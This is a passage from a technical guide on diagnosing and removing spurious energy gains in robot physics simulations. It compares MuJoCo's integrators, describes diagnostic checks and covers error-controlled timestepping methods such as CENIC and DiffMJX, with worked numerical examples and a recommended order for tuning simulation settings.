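If an energy gain disappears under an implicit integrator, the original integrator may still not be the source, because the implicit one may be removing energy that another part of the simulation adds. For a system that should conserve energy, RK4 at a short timestep is a better reference.

The last test is to cap the speed at which the engine separates overlapping bodies. If the launch disappears and the motion before it is identical with and without the cap, overlap correction caused the launch. The engineer can then measure the distance between the two shapes independently to check whether the overlap was real. The *XML Reference* lists no such cap for MuJoCo, but a longer contact time constant has a similar effect, and the contact override applies one value to every contact.

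All these tests depend on repeating the same commands. JJJK's humanoid moved at random, so without identical commands in each run or many runs per setting, JJJK couldn't tell whether a setting had delayed the launch.

### Comparing episodes instead of trajectories

A replay with a changed setting soon diverges from the original, even if neither simulation has a serious error, because robots in contact are chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow exponentially. For example, a foot that lands slightly earlier receives a different push, which changes the next landing. According to the MuJoCo documentation, even a different starting guess for the solver can quickly lead to a different trajectory.

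Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael measured this growth in a cart with two linked pendulums. They ran the same model with the same commands in different software releases. After the first step, the results differed by at most 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, the size of a rounding error. The difference then grew tenfold about every 32 steps and reached 0.064 by step 400. Someone who compared only the final states would have concluded that the physics had changed. In the Reacher arm, which is not chaotic, the difference between the same releases did not grow.

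Halving the timestep disturbs the motion far more than rounding does, so the trajectories separate sooner. A replay is therefore useful only for a short period around the suspected energy gain. To judge a whole gait, the engineer has to let the policy run freely at each timestep size, with the control step unchanged, over many episodes from a range of starting positions. The engineer then compares the average return and the average residual per second.

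Suppose the returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 200. With 100 episodes at each of the two timestep sizes, the difference between the average returns has a standard error of about 28. Chance could easily produce a drop of 20, but a drop of 300 would be hard to explain that way.

A policy's return may fall at a shorter timestep because the policy was using numerical energy, or because it depended on how the old timestep damped its joints or timed its contacts. The evidence for numerical energy is much stronger if the residual was large and positive at the old timestep and falls along with the return.

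### Built-in checks and automatic resets

MuJoCo can report kinetic and potential energy at every step, usually with little extra computation. The *XML Reference* calls energy monitoring "one of the best ways to assess the accuracy of a complex simulation" when the system should conserve energy. A walking robot doesn't conserve energy, so its energy readings are hard to interpret without accounting for the work done by its motors.

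A second check, called fwdinv, tests the constraint solver. In the forward direction, MuJoCo uses the iterative solver to calculate the acceleration from the applied forces. In the inverse direction, it uses an exact formula to calculate the forces that must have produced that acceleration. If the solver has converged, the two sets of forces agree. MuJoCo records the mismatch separately for joint forces and constraint forces.

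This check does not cover the other sources of energy. Both calculations use the same list of contacts, so they can give the same force for a false overlap. They also describe a single instant, so a small mismatch does not mean the integrator advances the motion correctly.

MuJoCo also reports how many iterations the solver used. Its default Newton solver usually needs 2 or 3, and sometimes none if the starting guess was good enough. A count that repeatedly reaches the limit is a sign that the solver is stopping before it converges.

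MuJoCo issues a warning when it automatically resets a simulation because of invalid or very large values. One example on Simulately reads "Nan, Inf or huge value in QACC", where QACC is the list of joint accelerations and NaN means "not a number". The page lists large joint forces, a long timestep and severe self-collision as possible causes, so the warning alone doesn't identify the fault.

MuJoCo's automatic reset is on by default and happens inside the step function. It returns the robot to its reference pose and sets its velocities to zero, and the learning program may continue without detecting the failure. The training log then shows an ordinary episode, perhaps with a slightly odd return. MuJoCo prints a warning only the first time each type occurs and clears its warning counters at every reset, so a program that checks them only between episodes can miss the failure. Turning off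 the "autoreset" option makes the failure visible. Alternatively, the program can count resets by checking when the simulation clock jumps back to zero.

In other set-ups, the invalid numbers reach the policy. mjlab's *FAQ & Troubleshooting* describes a typical result, which is an error message about an invalid standard deviation for the policy's random commands. The message points to the learning code, although the fault began in the physics. Stable-Baselines3, a library of learning algorithms, has a wrapper that stops the program and identifies the environment as the source of the invalid numbers.

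mjlab can instead end the affected episode and continue training. This keeps a long run alive, but the number of such endings belongs in the log, because otherwise they look like ordinary falls. For diagnosis, mjlab's *NaN Guard* describes a tool that keeps a rolling record of recent states and saves it with the model when the first invalid number appears.

*Debugging a new RL manipulation environment* describes using such a record after several training runs crashed when parts of the robot intersected. The gripper's contacts had been set very stiff.

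### Testing a simulator against known invariants

A correct simulation should preserve several quantities, including energy. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael based their diagnostic method on polynomial invariants, which are formulas of sums and products of the observed values that must stay zero or constant. For example, the squares of an angle's sine and cosine must add up to 1. Acrobot's energy is also a polynomial in its six observations, and it must stay constant when the motor is off.

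The method has two stages, screening and attribution. Screening calculates how far each invariant deviates in the simulator under test and compares this with a trusted reference. A significantly larger deviation shows which law the simulator breaks. Attribution then reconstructs the invariant from the faulty simulator's own motion and tests whether changing one physical constant at a time, such as a link's mass, can explain it.

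The researchers introduced 15 faults, one at a time, into their own versions of Acrobot and Reacher. Without measurement noise, screening detected all 15, correctly identified the broken invariants and raised no false alarms on two fault-free simulators. In all 7 cases where a constant was wrong, attribution identified which one. With a small amount of noise, screening detected 12 of the 15 faults, and attribution identified the wrong constant in only 2 of the 7 cases.

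Two of the fifteen faults were numerical. In one, explicit Euler replaced RK4, and in the other, the timestep was 0.2 seconds instead of 0.005. Screening flagged the energy in both cases, and attribution correctly did not trace either fault to a physical constant. But attribution produced the same result for a missing force term and for an unmodelled constant torque, so identifying numerical error would still require a replay at a shorter timestep.

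The choice of physical laws to check mattered more than the algebra used to analyze deviations from them. A standard statistical test given the same deviations identified the broken laws in 14 of the 15 cases. Comparing two simulators started from identical states was simpler and also detected every fault, even with noise, but it could not identify which law had failed.

The researchers could not recover Acrobot's energy formula from motion simulated at 0.2 seconds, its normal timestep in Gymnasium. Their search returned a single candidate, as it should have, but 62% of it was something other than the energy. At 0.01 seconds, they recovered the formula almost exactly. The long timestep also made errors in a link's mass or length harder to find. Screening could not locate errors of up to 30% at 0.2 seconds, but it located errors of 0.1% at 0.05 seconds. The published figures give the size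 of Acrobot's energy drift but not its direction, so they don't establish that the pendulum gains energy.

The method doesn't yet extend to walking robots. The tests included Hopper and HalfCheetah, two simulated runners, to check that the method would find no invariants where none exist, and it found none. Motors, damping and ground contacts all change a runner's energy.

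## Integrators and settings that remove the added energy

Once tests have located the source of the added energy, an engineer can usually stop it in more than one way. Almost every remedy also changes the robot's motion. For example, an implicit integrator damps it, and a softer contact lets the feet sink into the floor. A shorter timestep takes more computing time.

### MuJoCo's five integrators

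MuJoCo's integrators differ mainly in which forces they evaluate at the end of the step. Euler, implicitfast and implicit share one formula for the velocity. They need the acceleration at the new velocity v₁, which is still unknown, so they estimate it from the acceleration a₀ at the old velocity and the rate at which the forces change with velocity. According to MuJoCo's documentation, the result is

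(M + hD)(v₁ − v₀) = hMa₀

D describes how strongly the forces resist a change in velocity. For a single damper, it is the coefficient b. The term hD acts as extra inertia, which stops a strong damper from reversing the motion. In the earlier example, a 1-kilogram body with a damper of 2,500 newton-seconds per metre ended a 1-millisecond step moving backwards at 1.5 metres per second. With this formula, the body's effective inertia is 3.5 kilograms, and it ends the step moving forwards at 0.29 metres per second.

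| Integrator | Forces treated implicitly | Ellipsoid rolling down a slope | Complicated pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | Joint damping | Diverges quickly | Diverges quickly |
| implicitfast | Damping in joints, tendons and motors, fluid drag, and the gyroscopic torque of a single free body | Behaves well | Diverges quickly |
| implicit | The same, plus the velocity-dependent forces between linked bodies | Behaves well | Loses energy |
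| RK4 | None | – | Conserves energy well |
| discrete | Springs, damping, motor position feedback and contacts, and the gyroscopic torque of a single free body | Probably behaves well, as with implicitfast | MuJoCo recommends implicit for such mechanisms |

The ellipsoid diverges under Euler because D contains only joint damping, and a free body has no joints. The implicitfast integrator handles this case with a separate small calculation for each free body. It omits the forces between linked bodies because their derivatives take the most time to compute and make the equations slower to solve. MuJoCo's developers consider this omission acceptable because those forces change quickly only at high rotational speeds, which are uncommon unless a policy has learned to make the robot flail.

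The documentation recommends implicitfast for most models. It takes about as much computation as Euler, which remains available for compatibility with older models. RK4 suits systems that conserve energy or nearly do. The developers found it more accurate and more stable on such systems than the single-step integrators, even when those used the same computing time by running at a quarter of the timestep. But walking robots often have strong damping, and an integrator that treats this damping implicitly can be much more stable than RK4.

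For speed, even the implicit integrators explicitly calculate the damping in a tendon that connects two branches of the robot, such as two fingers of one hand. A user who adds such a tendon and sees vibration may therefore need a shorter timestep or less damping with any of these integrators.

Simulated motors can have their own stability limit. MuJoCo can model a motor whose output lags the command, closing a fraction h/T of the remaining gap in each step, where h is the timestep and T is the motor's time constant. If T is less than h, the output overshoots the command, and if T is less than h/2, it diverges. The alternative, filterexact, replaces h/T with 1 − exp(−h/T), which never exceeds 1, so it is stable for any time constant.

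### The discrete integrator

MuJoCo's Euler, implicitfast, implicit and RK4 integrators compute spring forces from known positions, which limits how stiff a spring can be. In September 2026, MuJoCo added a fifth integrator, discrete, that removes this limit. The documentation still describes discrete as under active development and subject to change.

The formula follows from evaluating the spring at the end of the step. If a is the average acceleration over the step, a body ends at x₀ + hv₀ + h²a, and the spring force there is −k(x₀ + hv₀ + h²a). Moving the unknown part to the left side adds h²k to the inertia. For a whole robot the equation is

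(M + hD + h²K)a = f₀ − hKv₀ + Jᵀf_c

K contains the stiffnesses, f₀ contains the ordinary forces at the start of the step, and f_c contains the constraint forces. A motor controller's position feedback contributes to K, and its damping contributes to D.

A 1-kilogram mass on a spring of 10,000 newtons per metre is simulated with a timestep of 30 milliseconds, so hω is 3. The mass starts at rest with the spring stretched by 10 millimetres, which stores 0.5 joules. In one step, semi-implicit Euler moves the mass to −80 millimetres and raises the energy to 36.5 joules. With the `discrete` option, the effective inertia is 10 kilograms, so the mass moves only to 1 millimetre and the energy falls to 0.05 joules.

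For an undamped spring this is the same as implicit Euler, so the motion cannot diverge at hω = 2 or any other value. The motion is still wrong, because the real mass would have swung to the far side of its rest position, at −9.9 millimetres.

The difference also matters for motor controllers. The example joint, with an inertia of 0.01 kilogram square metres, a kd of 5 and a timestep of 5 milliseconds, is stable up to a kp of 3,600 under implicitfast and has no upper limit on kp under discrete.

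Discrete also changes how MuJoCo calculates contacts. With the older implicit integrators, the constraint solver uses the plain inertia M, and the integrator then updates the velocity with M + hD. In the example joint, M is 0.01 and M + hD is 0.035, so the velocity changes by only 29% of the amount the solver calculated. A contact force that should have stopped a foot leaves it moving, and the overlap grows. Discrete uses the same effective inertia for both calculations. MuJoCo's documentation recommends it where stiff springs, position controllers or strong damping interact with contacts.

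The safeguard that replaces overly stiff contact springs takes effect when a contact's time constant multiplied by its damping ratio is less than the timestep. With a damping ratio of 1 and a 5-millisecond timestep, it affects time constants below 5 milliseconds. Turning the safeguard off doesn't make the simulation diverge, but as the time constant approaches zero, the engine removes the whole overlap in one step. A body overlapping another by 20 millimetres would then leave at about 4 metres per second. The safeguard doesn't apply to constraints that hold parts together, which keep the stiffness the user set.

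Several combinations limit what discrete can do:

- It leaves out the velocity-dependent forces between linked bodies, because they could make the solver's problem unsolvable by its usual methods.
- With the projected Gauss-Seidel solver, it treats tendons and motors explicitly, so a stiff controller has a stability limit again. Newton and conjugate gradients avoid this.
- The extra passes that suppress slipping use only an approximation of the effective inertia, without the tendon and motor terms.
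- Flexible bodies cause an error in combination with solvers that need the complete inertia in factorised form, because they are too stiff for explicit treatment.

MuJoCo models a cable as a tendon that pulls when taut and exerts no force when slack. The documentation recommends discrete for cables, but at long timesteps it advises keeping each cable's damping ratio below about 3, because the tension can otherwise alternate from step to step.

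The engine also now reports accelerations averaged over the timestep, as a physical sensor might measure them, so the same state gives different readings at different timesteps. If a policy observes an accelerometer, changing the timestep or the integrator changes its input.

### Damping that the robot does not have

Treating springs implicitly stabilizes the simulation by removing energy. At hω = 0.1, implicit Euler leaves about 0.005% of an oscillator's energy after 1,000 steps. The next table gives the real damper that would have the same effect.

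| hω | Equivalent damping, as a share of critical | Energy left after one oscillation of an undamped spring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 54% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 6% |
| 1 | 40% | 1% |

For short timesteps, the added damping coefficient is about h × k. A joint with a kp of 100 newton-metres per radian and a timestep of 5 milliseconds therefore behaves as though its kd were about 0.5 higher than specified. The difference is small if the specified kd is 5, but if it is 0.5, the simulated joint has twice the damping of the real one. MuJoCo's description of discrete as only slightly more damped than implicitfast below the old stability limit therefore fits a well-damped joint but not a lightly damped spring.

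A policy trains with whatever damping the simulation has. It might learn to land on a stiff leg and let the artificial damping absorb the vibration, but on the physical robot the leg would keep shaking. Artificial damping doesn't produce spectacular motion as added energy does, so an engineer is less likely to notice it. It shows up as a negative energy residual.

For a lightly damped joint, the engineer can lower kd in the model by about h × kp, as long as kd stays positive. The correction is approximate, and its size changes with the timestep. To check whether it is good enough, the engineer can compare the joint's response to a small push with its response in a simulation run at a tenth of the timestep.

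Implicit damping makes the opposite error and removes too little energy. In one step, the 1-kilogram body with the strong damper slows to 29% of its initial speed, but in the exact motion it would slow to 8%. Whether a joint is damped too much or too little therefore depends on its stiffness, its damping and the timestep.

MuJoCo's implicitfast integrator also removes energy from tumbling bodies. According to MuJoCo's documentation, a free body's kinetic energy never rises under this integrator if no force acts on it, and steady spin about a principal axis is almost exactly conserved. Tumbling is mildly damped, at a rate that grows with the square of the product of timestep and angular speed. To leading order, the loss equals the energy the explicit update would add. The tumbling body that gained 0.14% per 5-millisecond step would therefore lose 0.14% per step. If that rate persisted, it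 would lose almost a quarter of its energy in a second. The documentation recommends RK4 for long simulations of tumbling bodies.

### Timesteps set by an error estimate

All the methods so far require the user to choose one timestep for the whole simulation. With error-controlled integration, the user instead sets the desired accuracy, and the integrator adjusts the timestep as the motion changes. This is standard in engineering software for vehicles and machines, but rare in robotics, where stiff contacts force conventional versions to take tiny steps.

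CENIC, which Kurtz and Castro presented in November 2025, adapts the method to robots. For each step of length h it calculates the result twice, once with a single full step and once with two half-steps. The difference between the two results is the estimated error e. If e is within the tolerance ε, the simulation keeps the result of the half-steps and moves on. Otherwise it discards both results and tries again with a shorter step. In either case the next step length is

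h_new = 0.9 × h × √(ε/e)

The square root appears because the error of one step is proportional to h². The factor of 0.9 provides a margin. If the tolerance is 0.001 and a 10-millisecond step has an estimated error of 0.004, CENIC rejects the step and tries 0.9 × 10 × √0.25, or 4.5 milliseconds. After an accepted step, the next one can be up to five times longer, but CENIC ignores proposed increases of less than 20% so that the step length doesn't change constantly.

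Taking two half-steps and a full step requires solving for the contact forces three times. This takes less than three times the computation of a single solve because the three problems are similar and each can start from an earlier answer. CENIC also checks the shapes for contact only twice per step, while conventional implicit methods repeat that check in every iteration. Its solver can always solve the contact problem, whatever the step length, so CENIC never has to shorten a step merely because the solver failed, as other implicit methods do.

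Kurtz and Castro measure only the error in position. When a ball hits a table, its velocity changes so abruptly that a small difference in timing produces a large difference in velocity, so a method that monitored velocity error would take very short steps at every impact. Ignoring velocity error made CENIC more than ten times faster in scenes with many contacts.

This choice limits energy errors only indirectly. If the tolerance corresponds to 1 millimetre, a velocity error of roughly half a metre per second can go undetected in a 2-millisecond step, because it moves the body by only 1 millimetre. In the researchers' energy test, an undamped ball bounced 11 times in ten seconds, and the simulation lost energy in proportion to the step length. A second-order version of CENIC reduced the loss much faster as the steps shrank, but it was less stable and took 5 to 20 times as long on a difficult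 scene. Kurtz and Castro preferred the simpler version because they consider strict energy conservation rarely critical in robotics.

CENIC also treats motor controllers implicitly, including those that users write in separate code. At each step, it calculates how the controller's torque changes with velocity and includes that change in the contact problem. As a robot arm's controller was made stiffer, explicit treatment needed more and more steps, while implicit treatment did not. When a controller pushes a joint away from equilibrium, CENIC treats the torque explicitly instead and relies on shorter steps.

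### Where error control is faster, and where it is slower

The most demanding comparison uses a recording of a real two-armed robot dropping a spatula, a spoon and a mug into a bin, then tipping them onto a wire dish rack. Kurtz and Castro replayed the motion in simulation, with and without error control, and checked whether objects rattled or passed through one another.

| Setting | Speed relative to real time | Obvious errors |
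|---|---|---|
| Error control, tolerance 0.1 | 218% | Yes |
| Error control, tolerance 0.01 | 463% | Yes |
| Error control, tolerance 0.001 | 342% | No |
| Error control, tolerance 0.0001 | 132% | No |
| Fixed timestep, 20 ms | 102% | Yes |
| Fixed timestep, 10 ms | 180% | Yes |
| Fixed timestep, 2 ms | 43% | Yes |
| Fixed timestep, 1 ms | 21% | No |

Among the settings without obvious errors, the fastest with error control ran about 16 times as fast as the fixed timestep. Error control took short steps while the objects hit the rack and long ones while they lay still. The loosest tolerance was slower than the second loosest, and the longest fixed timestep was slower than the second longest, perhaps because rattling objects create extra contacts to solve. The researchers judged the errors by eye, so they could have missed small energy gains.

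In a second scene, 20 hard spheres and cubes fall into a box. Error control needed only half as many steps as a fixed timestep of 10 milliseconds, but it took 0.61 seconds instead of 0.26 because each step required several solutions. If a fixed timestep is already accurate enough and the motion has few quiet periods, the error estimate is unnecessary computation. Reducing the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.00001 in this scene also roughly quadrupled the computing time.

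Kurtz and Castro also compared CENIC with MuJoCo, Isaac Sim, Genesis and Drake by dropping heavy rabbit-shaped objects and an unpowered four-legged robot onto the floor. The computing times were similar, but the comparison measured only speed, and the engines had different contact settings. At a fixed timestep of 1 millisecond, the four-legged robot sank up to 31 millimetres into the ground in MuJoCo and 6.4 millimetres in CENIC, which used about a fifth more solver iterations. All the CENIC results came from a single processor thread simulating one scene, whereas Isaac Sim and Genesis are designed to run thousands of scenes together.

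Error control can't correct wrong inputs. If collision detection reports an overlap that doesn't exist, the full step and the half-steps can both respond to it and give matching results. CENIC also doesn't guarantee that thin objects stay apart. Its developers advise setting the tolerance slightly below the size of the smallest important feature in the scene.

### Adaptive steps for many robots at once

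Paulus, Geist and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control*, built DiffMJX by adding adaptive steps to MJX, the version of MuJoCo for graphics processors. They wanted to compute gradients, which describe how the outcome of a simulation changes with its starting conditions, but the fault they fixed also makes simulated bounces unreliable.

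In one simulated experiment, simple shapes were thrown at smoothly varied starting speeds onto a surface with a contact time constant of 5 milliseconds, a quarter of the usual value. With MJX's default timestep of 2 milliseconds, the distance of the throw oscillated rapidly as the speed varied, because a slight change in speed changed when within a timestep the shape hit the surface.

DiffMJX estimates the error by comparing a fifth-order formula with a fourth-order one, and repeats the step if the difference is too large. Together with smoother collision detection, this removed the oscillations. For a bouncing cube, it reduced the errors in the final position and the gradient by several orders of magnitude with the same computing time.

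The method slows down when contacts are very stiff or overlaps are very deep. Paulus and colleagues used it to estimate the size of a real 10-centimetre cube from recordings of its motion. When they started from a guess of 14 centimetres, the simulated cube began deep inside the table, and the steps became so short that the researchers abandoned the run. Loosening the tolerance let later runs finish.

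Parallel training makes this problem worse because the whole batch has to wait for the slowest robot before the policy can act again. This is true even though each simulated robot has its own step length, so an ordinary impact in one doesn't shorten the steps of the others. If each robot has a 0.1% chance of an exceptionally hard contact in any control step, at least one robot in a batch of 4,096 will have such a contact in 98% of control steps. These contacts may be more common early in training, when commands are nearly random.

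Paulus and colleagues suggest loosening the tolerance or ending the episode of any robot that exceeds a fixed number of steps. Ending episodes this way also teaches the policy to avoid hard contacts. That may be useful if such contacts would break a real robot, but it discourages legitimate hard landings.

### Fixed or automatic timesteps

MuJoCo's documentation leaves the user to find a comfortable timestep for each model, and DART's primer likewise treats the timestep as one of the main things to adjust when a simulation is unstable.

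Kurtz and Castro reply that the right timestep depends on too many things to choose well by hand, including object sizes, contact stiffness and controller rates. It can also change during a simulation, because a dropped object or a failed grasp may involve much faster motion than the motion the user tuned it for.

Their argument is especially strong for reinforcement learning, because a fixed timestep that is safe for walking may not be safe for the motions a policy produces late in training. But a fixed timestep also keeps the amount of computation the same for every robot in a batch, and training speed depends on that. CENIC's speed varies during a simulation, which its developers acknowledge is an obstacle to real-time use. They describe it as most effective for offline simulation and leave its value for training policies to future work.

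A project can use both approaches by training the policy with a fixed timestep and then checking it in an error-controlled simulation. If the robot's speed or return drops sharply in the check, the policy may have depended on numerical error. The error-controlled simulation is slower, but this adds little time because the check needs only a few hundred episodes, compared with billions of steps for training. If the engine has no error-controlled version, a check with a fixed timestep at a quarter of the training value serves much the same purpose.

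### Settings, and what each one distorts

The table lists the setting that addresses each cause of added energy. Setting names and defaults can change between releases, so they are worth confirming in the installed version.

| Cause | Setting | Name or default in particular engines | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forces change too fast for the step | Shorter timestep | MJX: 2 ms. Isaac Sim: 1/60 s | Nothing in the model, but training takes longer, and bodies may separate faster from existing overlaps |
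| Explicit damping or gyroscopic torque | Implicit integrator | MuJoCo: implicitfast, or implicit for linked pendulums | Tumbling bodies lose energy |
| Stiff motor controller | Implicit springs or drives | MuJoCo: discrete. PhysX: joint drives. DART: joint springs. Drake: CENIC | Adds damping of about h × kp |
| Very light link | Armature | Isaac Sim: 0 with PhysX, 0.1 with Newton | The joint accelerates too slowly if the value exceeds the motor's real inertia |
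| Solver stops too early | More iterations, or substeps | PhysX: position and velocity iterations. MuJoCo: iteration limit and tolerance | Enforces false overlaps more strongly |
| Overlap correction too fast | Longer contact time constant, or lower ERP | MuJoCo: 20 ms. Bullet: ERP | Contacts become soft and bodies sink deeper |
| Ejection from a deep overlap | Cap on separation speed | PhysX: maximum depenetration velocity | Bodies stay overlapped for longer, which changes grips and stacks |
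| Commands more violent than the real motor allows | Torque and speed limits | The robot model | Makes the robot too weak if the limits are below the real ones |

Kurtz and Castro point out that in MuJoCo, and in one of Drake's contact solvers, a sliding object hovers slightly above the surface. The gap grows with the sliding speed and the contact's damping, so raising the damping to stop a foot from bouncing could also change how it slides. A shorter timestep doesn't remove the gap, which comes from the contact model. A simulation can therefore give the same result at every timestep and still model sliding incorrectly.

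A cap on separation speed is safest when it is temporary. When Zhou and colleagues kept it on for whole episodes instead of a fraction of a second, it lowered success on some tasks. HyVLA's success rate on the five container tasks fell from 90.7% to 78.4%. The cap applies equally to false overlaps and to real ones that the engine must resolve quickly, such as the overlap between a gripper and the object it is squeezing.

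Limits on the speed of bodies are weaker still. They act after the error has occurred, so the energy below the limit remains. A limit of 5 metres per second would have reduced the 2.4 joules that the 10-gram can gained in the basket to 0.125 joules, still enough to lift the can more than a metre. The limit would also slow an object that should be moving fast, for example after a long fall. Torque limits are easier to justify, because every real motor has one. They restrict how violently a policy can provoke an error, but they don't remove the error.

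For stiff joints, DART's primer also suggests considering giving the joint its own spring and damper, which DART treats implicitly, before raising a controller's gains until the motion looks right. This suits a joint that contains a real spring or should hold one position. It works poorly for a motor whose target changes 50 times per second, unless the program can change the spring's rest position just as often.

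### An order of work

The settings affect one another, so the order in which an engineer changes them matters. A contact tuned with a 5-millisecond time step may behave differently with a 2-millisecond step, and an integrator that damps the robot's motion can hide a faulty contact. Changing the settings in the following order avoids most repeated work.

1. Repair the model. Masses, inertias, armature and torque limits should come from the real robot where possible. The engineer then runs one step without any commands and lists the contacts. Any deep overlap at this point comes from the starting positions or the collision shapes, and the remedy is to move the bodies or correct the shapes. If the engine has a known fault in collision detection, as PhysX 5.3.1 does, this is also the time to update it.

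2. Shorten the timestep until the energy and the return stop changing. The control step stays the same, and the ERP, if the engine uses one, comes down in proportion to the timestep.

3. Choose the integrator. In MuJoCo, implicitfast is the natural starting point. Discrete is worth testing if stiff controllers interact with contacts, and implicit or RK4 if the robot swings long chains of links quickly.

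4. Tune the contacts and the solver. The engineer raises the iteration limit until the forces stop changing, then sets the contact time constant or ERP so that feet and grippers neither sink too far nor bounce.

5. Lengthen the timestep for speed, and stop before the results depart from those of the short timestep.

Suppose that a policy trained at 5 milliseconds gives these averages over 100 episodes in the second stage:

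| Timestep | Physics steps per decision | Energy residual | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 4 | 6.0 J/s | 1,000 |
| 2.5 ms | 8 | 2.8 J/s | 760 |
| 1.25 ms | 16 | 0.3 J/s | 610 |
| 0.625 ms | 32 | 0.2 J/s | 605 |

The last two rows barely differ, so 1.25 milliseconds is short enough to serve as a reference. The policy's return of 1,000 depended heavily on the long timestep. With a better integrator and better contacts, the same policy might also score about 610 at 2.5 milliseconds, with a residual close to zero. Training could then use 2.5 milliseconds, which takes half as many physics steps as the reference.

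The old policy isn't worth keeping in this example, because it learned a gait that no longer gets a high return. A new policy trained with the corrected settings will move differently, and some of its movements may expose errors that the old one never triggered. The engineer repeats the comparison with the reference timestep on the new policy, and preferably on a few policies saved during training. If the return drops again, the engineer looks for the source again using the new motion.
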